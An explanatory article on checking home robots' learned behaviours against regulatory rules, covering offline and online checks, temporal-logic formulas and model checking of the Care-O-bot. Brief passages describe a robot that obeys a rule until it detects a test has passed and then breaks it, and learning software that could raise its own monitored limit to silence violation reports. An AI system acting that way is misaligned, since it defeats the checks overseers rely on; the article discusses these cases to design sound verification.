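# Checking a robot's learned behaviours against regulatory rules: offline and online assessment and the cost in downtime

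## How robots acquire new behaviours, and the two times at which they can be checked

Some robots keep learning after being sold or installed. They can acquire new behaviours (a behaviour is anything a robot does in response to a situation) that nobody examined before the robot went into service. Safety standards and approval procedures, however, mostly assume that someone assesses a machine once and that it then keeps behaving as it did during the assessment.

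In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) consider a home assistant robot, a mobile machine with at least one arm. It tidies, fetches deliveries and brings food and drink. They write that new behaviours may come from the user or from the robot's own analysis, and that there should be some mechanism to assess whether these behaviours are consistent with the regulations. The assessment can happen offline, while the robot stands idle and the owner accepts some downtime, or online, while the robot keeps working, which requires techniques fast enough to keep up. They do not specify the techniques or how long the downtime would last. They also expect that a system that learns at run time will need some sort of run-time verification, perhaps together with limits on what it can learn.

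Downtime is the time during which a robot cannot do its work because someone is assessing a behaviour. It matters little for a robot vacuum cleaner, but the home assistants that Fisher and colleagues consider also give medical reminders and may have to raise the alarm when an occupant falls ill, and they can do neither while switched off. It was also unclear in 2020 which regulations such a robot had to meet. Fisher and colleagues found very little regulation written for autonomous robots in the home, and authorities treated these machines variously as industrial robots, medical devices or ordinary electro-mechanical appliances.

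In an invented example, a man who keeps leaving the tap on teaches his home robot to go to the bathroom if the tap has run for ten minutes. The robot is also subject to a regulatory rule, meaning a requirement that comes from a law, a standard or a regulator rather than from the user. This rule, also invented, forbids the robot from being in an occupied bathroom, and a regulator who cared about privacy could easily write one like it. The behaviour and the rule are both sensible on their own, but a common reason for a tap to run for ten minutes is that somebody is filling a bath, so the behaviour will tend to send the robot in when the rule forbids it. If the man has forgotten the tap and the bathroom is empty, the same behaviour breaks no rule and may prevent water damage.

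### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues sort an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, and the tap behaviour involves all three. The reactions layer handles low-level feedback between sensors and motors, such as steering round a chair in the hall. They compare it to an aircraft's autopilot. The rules layer holds explicit, symbolic descriptions of what the system must do in normal circumstances, as the rules of the air do for a pilot. This layer includes the tap behaviour, the bathroom rule and preferences such as starting the heating one hour after a dinner reservation, which is their example for a software assistant.

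The principles layer is for situations that the rule-writers did not foresee, or in which keeping a rule would be worse than breaking it. For a pilot, the equivalent is airmanship. A software assistant must normally keep its user's data private, but in their view it should still be able to call the emergency services if it detects signs that the user may be unconscious. Similarly, in the bathroom example, the tap may have been running for ten minutes because the person who turned it on is lying on the floor.

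When a user has asked for a behaviour that conflicts with the regulations, Fisher and colleagues leave the principles layer to decide whether to use the behaviour or ignore it. This is a lot to ask of that layer. By their own review, formal methods have been applied to principles only a few times, and they know of no proposals for testing them, whereas model checking and testing are widely used on the rules layer. A robot that refuses to do something because of a minor illegality also quickly loses its owner's trust. Both are reasons to find the conflict early, when the owner can still reword the behaviour, rather than leave the robot to resolve it when it is about to act.

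### What a new behaviour is made of

A robot can receive the same intended behaviour as one line of text or as millions of numbers, and the possible checks depend heavily on the form it takes.

The simplest form is an if-then rule that the user enters through a screen, as in the teaching system of the Robot House, a research home for assistive robots in England. The tap behaviour is a rule of this kind, with one condition and one action. A checking program can read both, combine them with the robot's other rules and work through everything that might follow.

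A user might instead describe the task in words and have a language model write a program for it. Such programs call ready-made functions for sensing and moving, such as one that reads the flow sensor on the tap and another that drives the robot to a named room. People and checking tools can read these programs, but less easily than if-then rules, because programs have loops and stored values and because a function that finds people in a camera image usually contains a neural network. Fisher and colleagues describe two ways of examining code directly. Program model checking explores the possible executions of the actual program, which can be slow and complex. Static analysis scans the code for common faults without running it and is usually automatic, but the analyser has no information about what the programmer intended, so a tap program without bugs would pass even if it sent the robot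 into occupied bathrooms.

In learning from demonstration, a robot learns a task from recorded examples instead of written instructions. Someone steers the robot through the task repeatedly, and a training procedure uses the recordings to fit a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. This can work with few recordings. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how humanoid robots can improve after deployment, describes HumanPlus, a system whose policies put on a shoe, unloaded a shelf and folded clothes with success rates of 60 to 100 per cent after at most 40 demonstrations.

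A network that has learned in this way to visit the bathroom contains no line of code about taps or occupants. If every demonstration took place in an empty bathroom, no one can tell from the recordings or the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) what the robot will do when it meets someone there. *Structuring learning from demonstration to support verifiable robot control* (2026), a book chapter with examples from an assistive humanoid, breaks a robot's trustworthiness down into practical questions: whether it will function as its designers say it should, whether they know how it will fail, and what evidence they have about how it will continue after a failure. Learning from demonstration makes these questions particularly hard to answer. The chapter proposes giving the learning algorithm suitably structured models and building input from experts or end users into the learning,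 which amounts to choosing a form of behaviour with the later check in mind.

A robot can also improve a policy through its own trials, keeping the changes that raise a score. In DayDreamer, another system that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand and walk in only about an hour without a simulator, and later adapted to pushes within ten minutes.

### A laboratory case of self-improvement

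*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole cycle of trial and revision. It used eight stations, each with a pair of robot arms and a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs). The tasks included putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. With some human feedback, the agents first built what the experiment needed, including limits on how the robot could move, a program that used camera images and other readings to detect whether an attempt had succeeded, and a routine that put the objects back. The agents then worked alone. They read logs and research papers, changed the code or the training method, and tried again on the real robot. The result could be a program, a trained network or a mixture of the two.

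The agents reached a success rate of 99 per cent, with up to eight retries allowed. On pin insertion, one station took more than an hour and a half to approach a perfect success rate, while eight stations sharing their discoveries took about 40 minutes.

Xiao and colleagues call their success judge "verification", but it checks only whether the pin is in the hole. If the task had been to reach the bathroom promptly whenever the tap had run for ten minutes, a policy could have scored 100 per cent even if the robot had intruded on someone every time. A high score is evidence of compliance with a regulatory rule only if the scoring includes that rule.

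Another problem with trial-and-error learning is that the robot must carry out unfinished behaviours in order to finish them. In one pin-insertion run, the agents numbered their ideas up to at least 76, and a check on the final policy would have come too late for the earlier attempts. Hard limits protected the equipment by ending an attempt as soon as a movement left the safe range and by capping the grippers' force. Trying everything in simulation first would not have removed the problem. All three coding agents compared solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed at it on real robots, where friction and contact are less predictable. The robots also worked at fixed stations in a laboratory, where there were no residents to disturb.

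### How far robots change after deployment

Most humanoid robots do not yet learn new behaviours once they are at work. Their policies are typically trained once and then frozen, according to a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, who argue that robots should keep learning because homes, tasks, users and the robot's own body all change over years of use. They sort the ways of doing this by increasing autonomy. In self-learning, the robot picks up new skills from experience. In self-adaptation, it adjusts to changes in its surroundings, its body or its user. In self-optimization, it improves skills it already has. In self-generation, it creates the tasks, data or even rewards from which it then learns, so a checker may have to assess a behaviour whose purpose no person wrote down.

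Some changes are much smaller than retraining. GentleHumanoid, one of the systems in the survey, takes a force limit as an input to a fixed policy. A limit of 5 newtons is gentle enough to hold a balloon, and 15 is enough to help someone stand up. Changing the limit changes the robot's behaviour, but needs no new check if the whole range has already been checked. More broadly, Nguyen and colleagues find that recent systems often put their changes into prompts, code or adapters (small add-on modules) and leave the main network alone. Such changes are easier to test, reverse and audit than changes to the weights. This is encouraging for anyone who has to approve a learned behaviour, though an adapter is still a neural network component, and being able to remove it doesn't mean knowing what it will do.

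A worn joint or a new gripper can change what a robot does even when its software stays the same. It also makes the model that a checker relies on less accurate. An approval therefore applies to a behaviour on a particular body in a particular condition.

### Verification and testing

Verification means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement. Formal methods do this with mathematics. In model checking, for example, a program takes a precise requirement and a model of the system, and searches every state the model can reach. If no run of the model breaks the requirement, this proves that the model meets it. Otherwise, the checker returns a run that breaks it, step by step. Testing means running the system and observing what it does. It needs no model, but it covers only the runs that someone tries, so it can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none.

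A tester might leave the tap on fifty times, see the robot arrive every time and conclude that the behaviour works, without ever testing it with a person in the bath. A model checker would check the case of the occupied bathroom, but only if the model includes people. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model is an abstraction of the real system and therefore incomplete, and that a proof about it is only as accurate as the model and the requirement. They find no single method sufficient for certifying autonomous systems.

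### Offline checks and two kinds of online check

An offline check is done while the robot, or at least the new behaviour, is out of use. Disabling only the new behaviour can reduce downtime, because the robot may be able to go on fetching the post while the tap behaviour is disabled. An online check is done while the robot stays in operation, and the term refers to two quite different jobs.

Offline assessment checks a whole new behaviour before the robot adopts it. When the owner enters the tap behaviour, a program on the robot's spare computing capacity, or on another machine, looks for a situation in which that behaviour would break the bathroom rule, while the robot lays the table. The robot then adopts the behaviour, refuses it or returns it to the owner for rewording, perhaps as "if the tap has run for ten minutes and the bathroom is empty".

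The other job is to check each action during execution, after the robot has adopted the behaviour. When the tap runs, the robot sets off for the bathroom, but at the door a check on its next movement finds the room occupied and stops it. The check blocks only that movement, so the robot will set off again the next time someone runs a bath.

Checks on whole behaviours and checks on single actions have very different deadlines. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a fast loop, in which a fixed policy chooses actions over milliseconds to seconds, from a slow loop, in which updates to the robot arrive over hours to months. They add that a self-evolving robot's updates need approval as well as its individual actions. A check on a whole behaviour belongs to the slow loop and can take minutes or longer, although they consider it an open problem to run such checks on board for years within the robot's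 limits of energy, heat and memory. A check on an action has to fit inside the fast loop. The policies in Xiao and colleagues' experiments issued 30 commands a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds to check each one. The agents tuned their image check for the zip tie to return a result within 150 milliseconds, which was fast enough for scoring attempts but would lag four or five commands behind if used to approve commands. A robot rolling slowly towards a bathroom door could manage with a slower check, since it has room to stop.

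The two kinds of check also fail in different ways. Approval before adoption relies on a model of the household, and if the model omits people walking into a bathroom after the robot has arrived, the approval is unreliable. A check during execution relies on sensors and on a safe action still being available. If someone walks in while the robot is in the bathroom, the robot is already in an occupied bathroom and can only leave.

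"Online" and "offline" have other uses in the literature. In machine learning, "online" often describes learning while the robot operates, regardless of any checking, and Nguyen and colleagues use it in that sense. In runtime verification, a program compares the current run of a system with a formal requirement. Fisher and colleagues note that this mostly happens online, but they also call it offline when the program analyses recorded data after a mission, which need not cause any downtime.

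Whether the check happens before adoption or during execution, the bathroom rule must be written in a form that the checking program can evaluate. This is often a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. The English sentence is too imprecise. For example, it does not specify whether a robot already in the bathroom breaks the rule as soon as the door opens or only if it stays.

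## Writing regulatory rules as properties a program can check

A property is a regulatory rule rewritten in a formal language so that a program can decide whether a model or a recorded run satisfies it. An engineer first restates the legal text as a sentence whose terms a machine can measure, then turns that sentence into a formula. Most of the worked examples come from road traffic, where the rules are detailed and apply to whoever is driving.

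German traffic law, for instance, requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. A machine cannot measure "far enough" until someone defines it. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a language model, uses this definition:

safe distance = v² / 2a − w² / 2b + v·t

Here v is the car's speed and w the speed of the vehicle ahead, a and b are their maximum braking rates, and t is the car's reaction time. The safe distance is the car's braking distance minus that of the vehicle ahead, plus the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second and brake equally hard, the braking distances cancel out, and a reaction time of one second gives a safe distance of 30 metres. The measurable sentence is then "the gap is never smaller than the safe distance". *SanDRA* applies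 such rules in its verification step because a language model might interpret them ambiguously if they were only part of its prompt.

The bathroom rule, that the robot must not be in an occupied bathroom, also needs terms that a program can check. "In the bathroom" could mean that any part of the robot has crossed the threshold. A robot that reaches in from the hall to turn off the tap would then break the rule if the bathroom were occupied. "Occupied" could mean that a sensor has detected an adult-sized body inside during the last second, which would exclude a cat but also a baby.

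### "Always" and "eventually"

Linear temporal logic treats time as a sequence of steps and adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". "Always p" (written G p) is true if p holds now and at every later step. "Eventually p" (F p) is true if p holds now or at some later step. "Next p" (X p) is true if p holds at the following step. "p until q" (p U q) is true if q holds now or at some later step and p holds at every step before then.

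With two basic statements, "inside" for the robot and "occupied" for the bathroom, the rule can take either of these forms:

- No presence: always not (inside and occupied), or G ¬(inside ∧ occupied)
- No entry: always, if the robot is outside now and inside at the next step, the bathroom is unoccupied at that next step, or G((¬inside ∧ X inside) → X ¬occupied)

Suppose that the robot enters an empty bathroom to turn off the tap, somebody walks in, and the robot goes on mopping the floor for ten minutes. It has kept the no-entry rule but broke the no-presence rule as soon as the person came in, and would have done so even if it had started to leave immediately. A robot that enters while somebody is in the bath breaks both rules.

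The choice matters when the owner rewords the tap behaviour as "if the tap has run for ten minutes and the bathroom is empty". A checker can approve this under the no-entry rule, provided that the robot checks for people right up to the threshold and its sensors are reliable. Under the no-presence rule, a checker whose model lets people walk in at any time will always find a counterexample (a run that breaks the rule). The owner could then satisfy the rule only by keeping the robot out of the bathroom or giving it a way to keep people out. A regulator would probably want a compromise in which the robot must not enter an occupied bathroom and must leave within ten seconds if somebody comes in.

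### Deadlines and margins

Linear temporal logic cannot express the ten-second limit because its operators describe only the order of events. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic instead, where each operator can carry a time interval. In this logic, the additional requirement for the bathroom becomes "always, if the robot is inside and the bathroom is occupied, then within ten seconds at least one of these is no longer true". The no-entry rule is still needed, because without it the robot could enter an occupied bathroom as long as it left within ten seconds.

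Signal temporal logic also has time intervals, and its basic statements compare measured quantities with limits. *FixDrive* (2025), a method for repairing the behaviour of self-driving vehicles, uses a language based on it, together with existing formal versions of Chinese and Singaporean traffic law. A program can evaluate a simple rule such as "always (speed < 60)" on the record of a simulated drive.

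Such formulas can give a number, called robustness, as well as a verdict. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, lists this among the advantages of temporal logic. Robustness is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if the run violates it, and its size is the margin of satisfaction or violation.

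Suppose the rule is "always keep at least 0.5 m away from people" and the robot measures distances of 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 m. The margin is the distance minus 0.5, which gives 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin, here −0.1, which means the robot broke the rule by 10 cm. If the recording had stopped one measurement earlier, the robustness would have been 0.1. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin, so the same four measurements satisfy "eventually be at least 0.5 m away" with a robustness of 0.7. When statements are combined, "and" takes the smaller value and "or" takes the larger, while "not" reverses the sign.

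The margin reveals near misses. A tester who sees it shrink from 0.7 to 0.1 as the hall gets more crowded knows where to look for a violation, and would learn little from the passes alone. But the margin reflects only the worst moment, so a robot that comes within 0.4 m of someone for a second scores −0.1, the same as one that follows them at that distance all day. Margins in different units are also hard to combine, because whether a distance or a speed is smaller depends on the units chosen. "Occupied" has no natural margin, although an engineer could use the robot's distance from the threshold while somebody is inside.

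### Safety and liveness

A safety property states that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a particular moment, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. Both versions of the bathroom rule are safety properties. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that whenever an occupant falls, the robot eventually raises the alarm. No finite recording can show a violation of this property, because the robot might still raise the alarm after the recording ends.

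A duty to act becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. Under the rule "Whenever an occupant falls, the robot raises the alarm within one minute", a violation is certain once a minute has passed after a fall without an alarm. Anyone who wants to check a working robot against such a duty therefore has good reason to ask the regulator for a time limit.

A robot that never moves satisfies every version of the bathroom rule, so a set of properties that contains only prohibitions would allow a robot that is useless and, if someone falls, dangerous. Duties to act can also conflict with prohibitions. A robot that must go to anyone who has fallen cannot obey both rules when somebody is lying on the bathroom floor. Writing the rules formally makes it possible to find such conflicts in advance, though someone still has to decide which rule takes priority. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using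 Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating traffic rules into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and running several of them in parallel to identify rules that may conflict.

### What resists translation

Some traffic rules can now be turned into formal specifications for checking tools, though the translations have gaps. Fisher and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2020, when they wrote that this was not yet possible for written standards. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) call traffic rules fuzzy and not well defined, but they wrote a set for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluated it on a public dataset.

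Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues worked with a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to identify the rules in the German road traffic act that are relevant to motorway driving (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). They found more than 160 and formalised 111; most of the others only define terms. The 111 rules needed more than 600 terms, and the team could not fully define nearly 60 of them, about half because the legal concept itself was vague. Several rules can depend on the same term, so these gaps left only 62 per cent of the 111 rules complete.

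One such term is "generally", in the rule on following distance. It allows for exceptions, such as vehicles driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic, but nobody can list them all. The team therefore wrote each rule as two formulas, one true only if the driver has certainly complied and the other true only if the driver has certainly broken the rule. For the distance rule, the violation formula excludes convoys and, in the printed version, speeds of 10 metres per second or less. If a car that is not in a convoy follows too closely at walking pace, neither formula is true, and a lawyer has to decide. The bathroom rule could also have two formulas. A person in view of the camera certainly occupies the room, and an open and visibly empty room is certainly unoccupied. If the door is closed and there is no sound behind it, neither formula is true.

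Even a precise formula can be wrong if engineers and lawyers use its terms differently. Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem, and hold that two parties understand a term in the same way only if they apply it to exactly the same things. In their example, engineers train a vehicle's vision system on wheeled vehicles, but a lawyer's concept of a vehicle does not require wheels. The researchers do not expect a perfect match, but they want a legal expert to agree as often as possible when the system judges a situation lawful.

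Language models can now do much of the translating. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports capturing the necessary temporal meaning of 83.9 per cent of the sections of Virginia traffic law on which it was evaluated. This figure is not comparable with the German 62 per cent, because a formula can have the right temporal structure while its terms remain vague. Errors in temporal structure can also be easy to miss, as in a formula that *NeuroSTAR* presents as an illustration of its strengths. The law in question requires drivers to pull over and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren and lights on, and to stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. The formula requires that the car *eventually* be stopped at the side of the road and remain there until the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching. Since "eventually" has no deadline, a driver who ignores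 the siren and parks at the roadside an hour later also satisfies the formula, because by then nothing is approaching and the duty to wait ends at once. The best protection against such mistakes is to test each formula on runs that a lawyer has already judged, including unlawful ones. Westhofen and colleagues did something similar in simulation, with cases of both compliance and violation, but only for 26 of their rules.

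Robot safety standards raise a further difficulty, because many of their requirements do not concern the robot's behaviour. Some do, and these are easy to write as formulas. As *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains, the specification ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure of a collision between a robot and a person, with a separate limit for each region of the body. Each limit could become a formula such as "always (force on the hand ≤ limit for the hand)". But the same family of standards also regulates where to put safety fences, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, is more closely aligned with general standards on risk assessment and on writing instruction handbooks. Such duties fall on manufacturers and installers, and people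 have to check them by reading documents and inspecting sites rather than by observing the robot's behaviour. Nobody seems to have counted how many requirements in robot standards could become formulas, as has been done for traffic law, so it is unclear how much of a standard for home robots could be written this way.

### Why no checker can judge every robot

*Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) proves that, even if the formula is perfect, no program can take an arbitrary robot's software and correctly report whether the robot will always comply. In the paper's model, a robot repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting under a fixed program, which the checker can read. The rule must be non-trivial, which roughly means that robots have a real choice between keeping it and breaking it. The checker must give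 a correct yes or no for every robot, and may not answer "I don't know".

The proof for robots with unlimited memory starts from a robot that always complies with the rule. A modified copy of it also runs a hundred steps of an unrelated computation in each cycle, and starts breaking the rule if that computation ever finishes. Checking whether the copy always complies therefore requires determining whether the computation ever finishes. No algorithm can do this for every computation, a limit known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

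Real robots have limited memory, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give another proof. In it, a robot can send another robot either a lawful message or an unlawful one, such as an incitement to break the law. The robot's program includes the checker, and before sending anything, the robot runs the checker on its own program in its present situation. It sends the unlawful message if the verdict is that it will comply, and the lawful one if the verdict is that it will not. Any deterministic checker small enough for the robot to run will therefore give the wrong verdict on a robot built this way.

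In a follow-up paper, *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) describe a robot's behaviour as the set of all endless sequences of situations and responses that it could produce. They show that, under some mild conditions, no algorithm can decide from the program whether all these sequences satisfy a non-trivial rule. One condition is that a violation still counts if the robot idles first, which is true of the bathroom rule. They also consider a tester who both reads the program and tries the robot in situations they choose. A robot that can detect the end of the test and learn the verdict defeats this tester by obeying the rule until it has passed and then breaking it.

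These proofs are sound, but Wiedermann and van Leeuwen themselves note that the question is decidable when finite-state machines can describe both the robot's behaviour and the rule. The tap behaviour, a few other if-then rules and a simple model of the household together form such a machine, and finite-state machines can also describe the rules in the bathroom formulas. Given enough time, a checker can then always reach an answer, although the answer applies only to the model. Any robot with limited memory is strictly a finite-state machine, but a single kilobyte of memory can be in 2 to the power of 8,192 different states, so checkers work on simplified models.

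The theorems assume that an approval procedure always answers, but a real one can decline to. It can approve the behaviours that it proves compliant and refuse all others, including the robot that consults its own checker. It will then refuse some harmless behaviours. The main proof in the 2022 paper can be extended to show that this is unavoidable if robots may run any kind of program, because no procedure could confirm every compliant program, even with unlimited time. How often a checker refuses harmless behaviours in practice depends on what the robot is allowed to learn. A checker for short if-then rules might rarely have to, while one for arbitrary code or large neural networks might refuse nearly everything. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann reach a similar conclusion. In 2021 they suggested limiting the permitted programs, and in 2022 they suggested methods that build systems to be correct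 from the start.

An "ethical governor", a component that keeps a robot from acting unethically while it works, doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It can wait until the program issues a command and then block it. The proofs do not show that this must fail, so the conclusion that they also rule out ethical governors goes too far.

### Who may change the formula

A formula that suited the robot when it was approved may not suit it later. If the robot's wheels wear down and it takes 12 seconds to leave the bathroom, it will break the ten-second limit whenever someone walks in. A monitor, a program that compares the running robot with the formula, would report each violation but not whether the robot had become worse or the limit no longer suited the circumstances. If the robot's learning software could edit the formula, it could stop these reports by raising the limit to 30 seconds.

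Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, separates proposing a revision from accepting it. An AI component that need not be trusted proposes changes to rules of the form "when A happens, B must follow within a certain time, with at least a certain probability", and a separate program decides whether to accept them. Before deployment, the designer marks some triggers and required responses as a protected core and fixes the permitted range of time limits and probabilities. The program rejects any proposal that alters the core or leaves the range. It tests the others on new events, because the events that prompted a proposal would favour it. The old rule stays in force during testing, and it still applies to any duty that arose under it after a revision is accepted. If someone walks in on the robot five seconds before the limit rises from 10 seconds to 30, the robot still has only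 10 seconds to leave.

The title refers to a failure that these structural checks miss. In a simulated hospital, staff had to respond to low-oxygen alarms, and the AI component proposed extending the time limit from three units to eight. The protected response was unchanged. Under the new limit, staff responded in time to 95.3 per cent of all alarms but only 60.8 per cent of critical alarms, which were about a tenth of the total. A test of the overall rate accepted the revision after 3,321 alarms. Lanotte's full procedure, which also tests the protected cases separately, never accepted it. In a more extreme simulation, protected cases were no more than 5 per cent of the total, and all of them failed. The overall test still accepted the revision in every run, while the full procedure never did. All the experiments used synthetic data.

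Testing rare cases separately takes a lot of evidence. With a required success rate of 90 per cent and the error allowance in Lanotte's example, the procedure needs 928 protected cases even if none fails. If one case in a hundred is protected, that means about 92,800 cases in all. If someone walks in on the home robot twice a week and every such event is protected, collecting 928 would take almost nine years. Data from many homes would shorten the wait, but only if the homes were similar enough for results from one to apply to another. Acceptance also guarantees nothing about later events unless conditions stay as they were during the test.

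Lanotte lets the designer define the core, which makes sense for a hospital's own service targets. A regulatory rule comes from outside, so neither the designer nor the owner should be able to relax it, for example by replacing "never" with a 90 per cent threshold. If the regulator set the ten-second limit, that should be fixed too. The manufacturer could still let the robot adjust stricter limits of its own, for example by aiming to leave within six seconds.

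The meaning of the basic statements needs the same protection. Lanotte's method takes as given whether a statement such as "occupied" is true at a particular moment. In a robot, a person detector determines this. An update that makes the detector less sensitive to someone lying still in a bath would weaken the bathroom rule without changing the formula.

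## Offline checking of rule-based behaviours by model checking

Once the bathroom rule is written as a formula, a model checker can search a model of the robot and its household for a run in which the robot breaks the rule. When a behaviour is already an if-then rule, an engineer can write most of the robot's part of the model directly from it.

### Building and searching a model

Take the reworded behaviour, "if the tap has run for ten minutes and the bathroom is empty, go to the bathroom", and the no-entry rule, under which the robot must not enter an occupied bathroom. A small model needs only four Boolean facts, which are facts that are either true or false:

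- the tap has been running for ten minutes
- somebody is in the bathroom
- the robot is on its way to the bathroom
- the robot is in the bathroom

A state is one combination of these facts. Four facts have 16 combinations, but the robot cannot be both on its way and already there, which leaves 12.

The engineer then writes down which states can follow which. If the robot is idle, the tap has run for ten minutes and the bathroom is empty, the robot is on its way at the next step. At the step after that it is inside, and it stays until the tap is off. The robot's rules don't control the residents, so in the model the tap and the occupancy of the bathroom can change freely at every step. Each state therefore has four possible successors, which makes 48 transitions in all.

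The checker starts from a state in which the robot is idle, the tap is off and the bathroom is empty. It visits every state that can come next, then every state that can follow those, and skips any it has already seen. After three rounds it has reached all 12 states, and in the third round it finds this counterexample:

1. The robot is idle, the tap is off and the bathroom is empty.
2. The tap has now run for ten minutes, and the bathroom is still empty.
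3. The robot is on its way, and somebody walks into the bathroom.
4. The robot enters the occupied bathroom.

The robot looked for people only before it set off. If the owner adds a second look on arrival, so that the robot turns back if the bathroom is occupied, the checker still finds a violation, in which the robot and a person go in during the same step. The engineer can remove this violation by having people move first within each step, before the robot looks and moves. The checker then finds no violation, which proves that the model obeys the no-entry rule. But this order assumes that nobody can enter between the robot's last look and its own entry, and someone should test that on the real robot.

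Properties with "eventually" need a different search, because no finite run can violate them. A model with finitely many states can run forever only by revisiting a state, so the checker looks for a loop in which the required event never happens.

### The Care-O-bot in the Robot House

*The fridge door is open* (Dixon, Webster and colleagues, 2014) applied model checking to the Care-O-bot, a commercially available robot with an arm and a movable tray, used in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. The robot's database held 31 behaviours, each with a condition and a list of actions. The robot ran one behaviour at a time. Each behaviour had a fixed priority between 0 and 90, and if several conditions held at once, the robot ran the behaviour with the highest priority. It finished that behaviour unless the designers had marked it as interruptible and the condition for a higher-priority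 behaviour was met.

One behaviour applies when the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet told the user. The robot turns its lights yellow, drives to the living room, turns its lights white, announces that the fridge door is open and offers choices on its screen. This behaviour has priority 60 and is not interruptible. Answering the doorbell has priority 70. Going to the kitchen has priority 40 and is interruptible.

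Dixon and colleagues translated the behaviours by hand into the input language of NuSMV, an open-source model checker. They let the sensors change freely, so that the doorbell could ring or the fridge door open at any moment. The model had 130,593 reachable states, and they checked seven properties on it:

| Property | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the user has not been told, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then says so | False | 11.1 |
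| The same, provided that the robot has selected the fridge behaviour | True | 12.3 |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | False | 7.7 |
| The same, provided that the robot selects the kitchen behaviour | False | 9.3 |
| If someone is on the sofa with the television on, and the robot's goal of watching television has been off for an hour, it eventually goes to the sofa and suggests watching | False | 11.6 |
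| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | True | 6.4 |
| If the fridge alert comes due during a trip to the kitchen, the robot breaks off the trip at the next step, unless it is moving its tray | True | 6.9 |

The seven checks took 65 seconds in total on a desktop PC with 4 GB of memory. The team had switched off counterexamples, which would have shown an owner why a behaviour had failed but would have taken longer to produce.

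The researchers had predicted every result. All four failures arise because the robot may have something more urgent to do. Some of these failures are harmless. For example, if the doorbell rings and somebody shuts the fridge while the robot is at the front door, the robot may never mention the fridge, so the first property is false. To exclude such runs, an engineer would have to reword the property, for instance by requiring the announcement only if the fridge door stays open.

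None of the seven properties was a regulatory rule, so although the study is good evidence that a computer can search a home robot's rules in about a minute, it is much weaker evidence that the search will catch breaches of regulation. In the 2020 talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon described properties like these as at least a sanity check and said it would be better to try some that relate to the robot's requirements. The team did find a small bug, a wrongly set flag, but by reading the behaviours rather than by running the checker.

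Because behaviours have priorities, adding one can mean checking the others again. The Care-O-bot's reminders to take medicine have priority 50 and are interruptible. If the owner gave the tap behaviour priority 55, a running tap could stop the robot in the middle of a reminder. A check of the bathroom rule alone would miss this, so the older properties must be checked again too, unless earlier proofs can be reused. Dixon's collaborators also developed a simpler check for taught behaviours, which compares only their conditions and priorities.

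### One robot and two households

Webster and several of the same researchers had already modelled the Care-O-bot differently, and Dixon and colleagues compare the two approaches. Webster's group used Brahms, a language for modelling teams of people and machines, and software that translates Brahms models for another model checker, SPIN. In their model, the household changed only through the daily activities of one person, who could go to the kitchen or the living room, watch television, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. The doorbell never rang, and the model left out priorities and interruptions.

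The researchers proved four properties of the earlier model, including that a robot sent to the kitchen eventually gets there. Each proof took 20 to 30 seconds. Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of these properties for a later model. Both sets of results are correct, because the earlier model allowed only one behaviour to come due at a time, so no other behaviour could interfere with what the robot was doing.

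The earlier model was also about five times as large, with at least 652,573 states, although less could happen in it. Dixon and colleagues attributed its slower checks to features of Brahms that the Care-O-bot's rules did not need. A large number of states therefore does not show that a model is realistic.

For a prohibition such as the bathroom rule, letting the modelled household behave in any way is safer, because a proof then covers residents with any habits. This works less well for a duty to act. If the doorbell in the model can ring forever, the robot may never deliver a medicine reminder, and the checker will report a violation that no real household would produce. The engineer then has to add an assumption, such as that the doorbell eventually stops, and whoever approves the robot needs to know about that assumption.

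### Generating the model automatically

The search took about a minute, but building the model took much more work. Dixon recalled that just understanding how the robot schedules its behaviours took a lot of close work with the Hertfordshire team. The database also changed as researchers removed old behaviours and added new ones, and a model built by hand is soon out of date. The same problem arises when a robot learns from its owner, but there is no engineer in the home to update the model.

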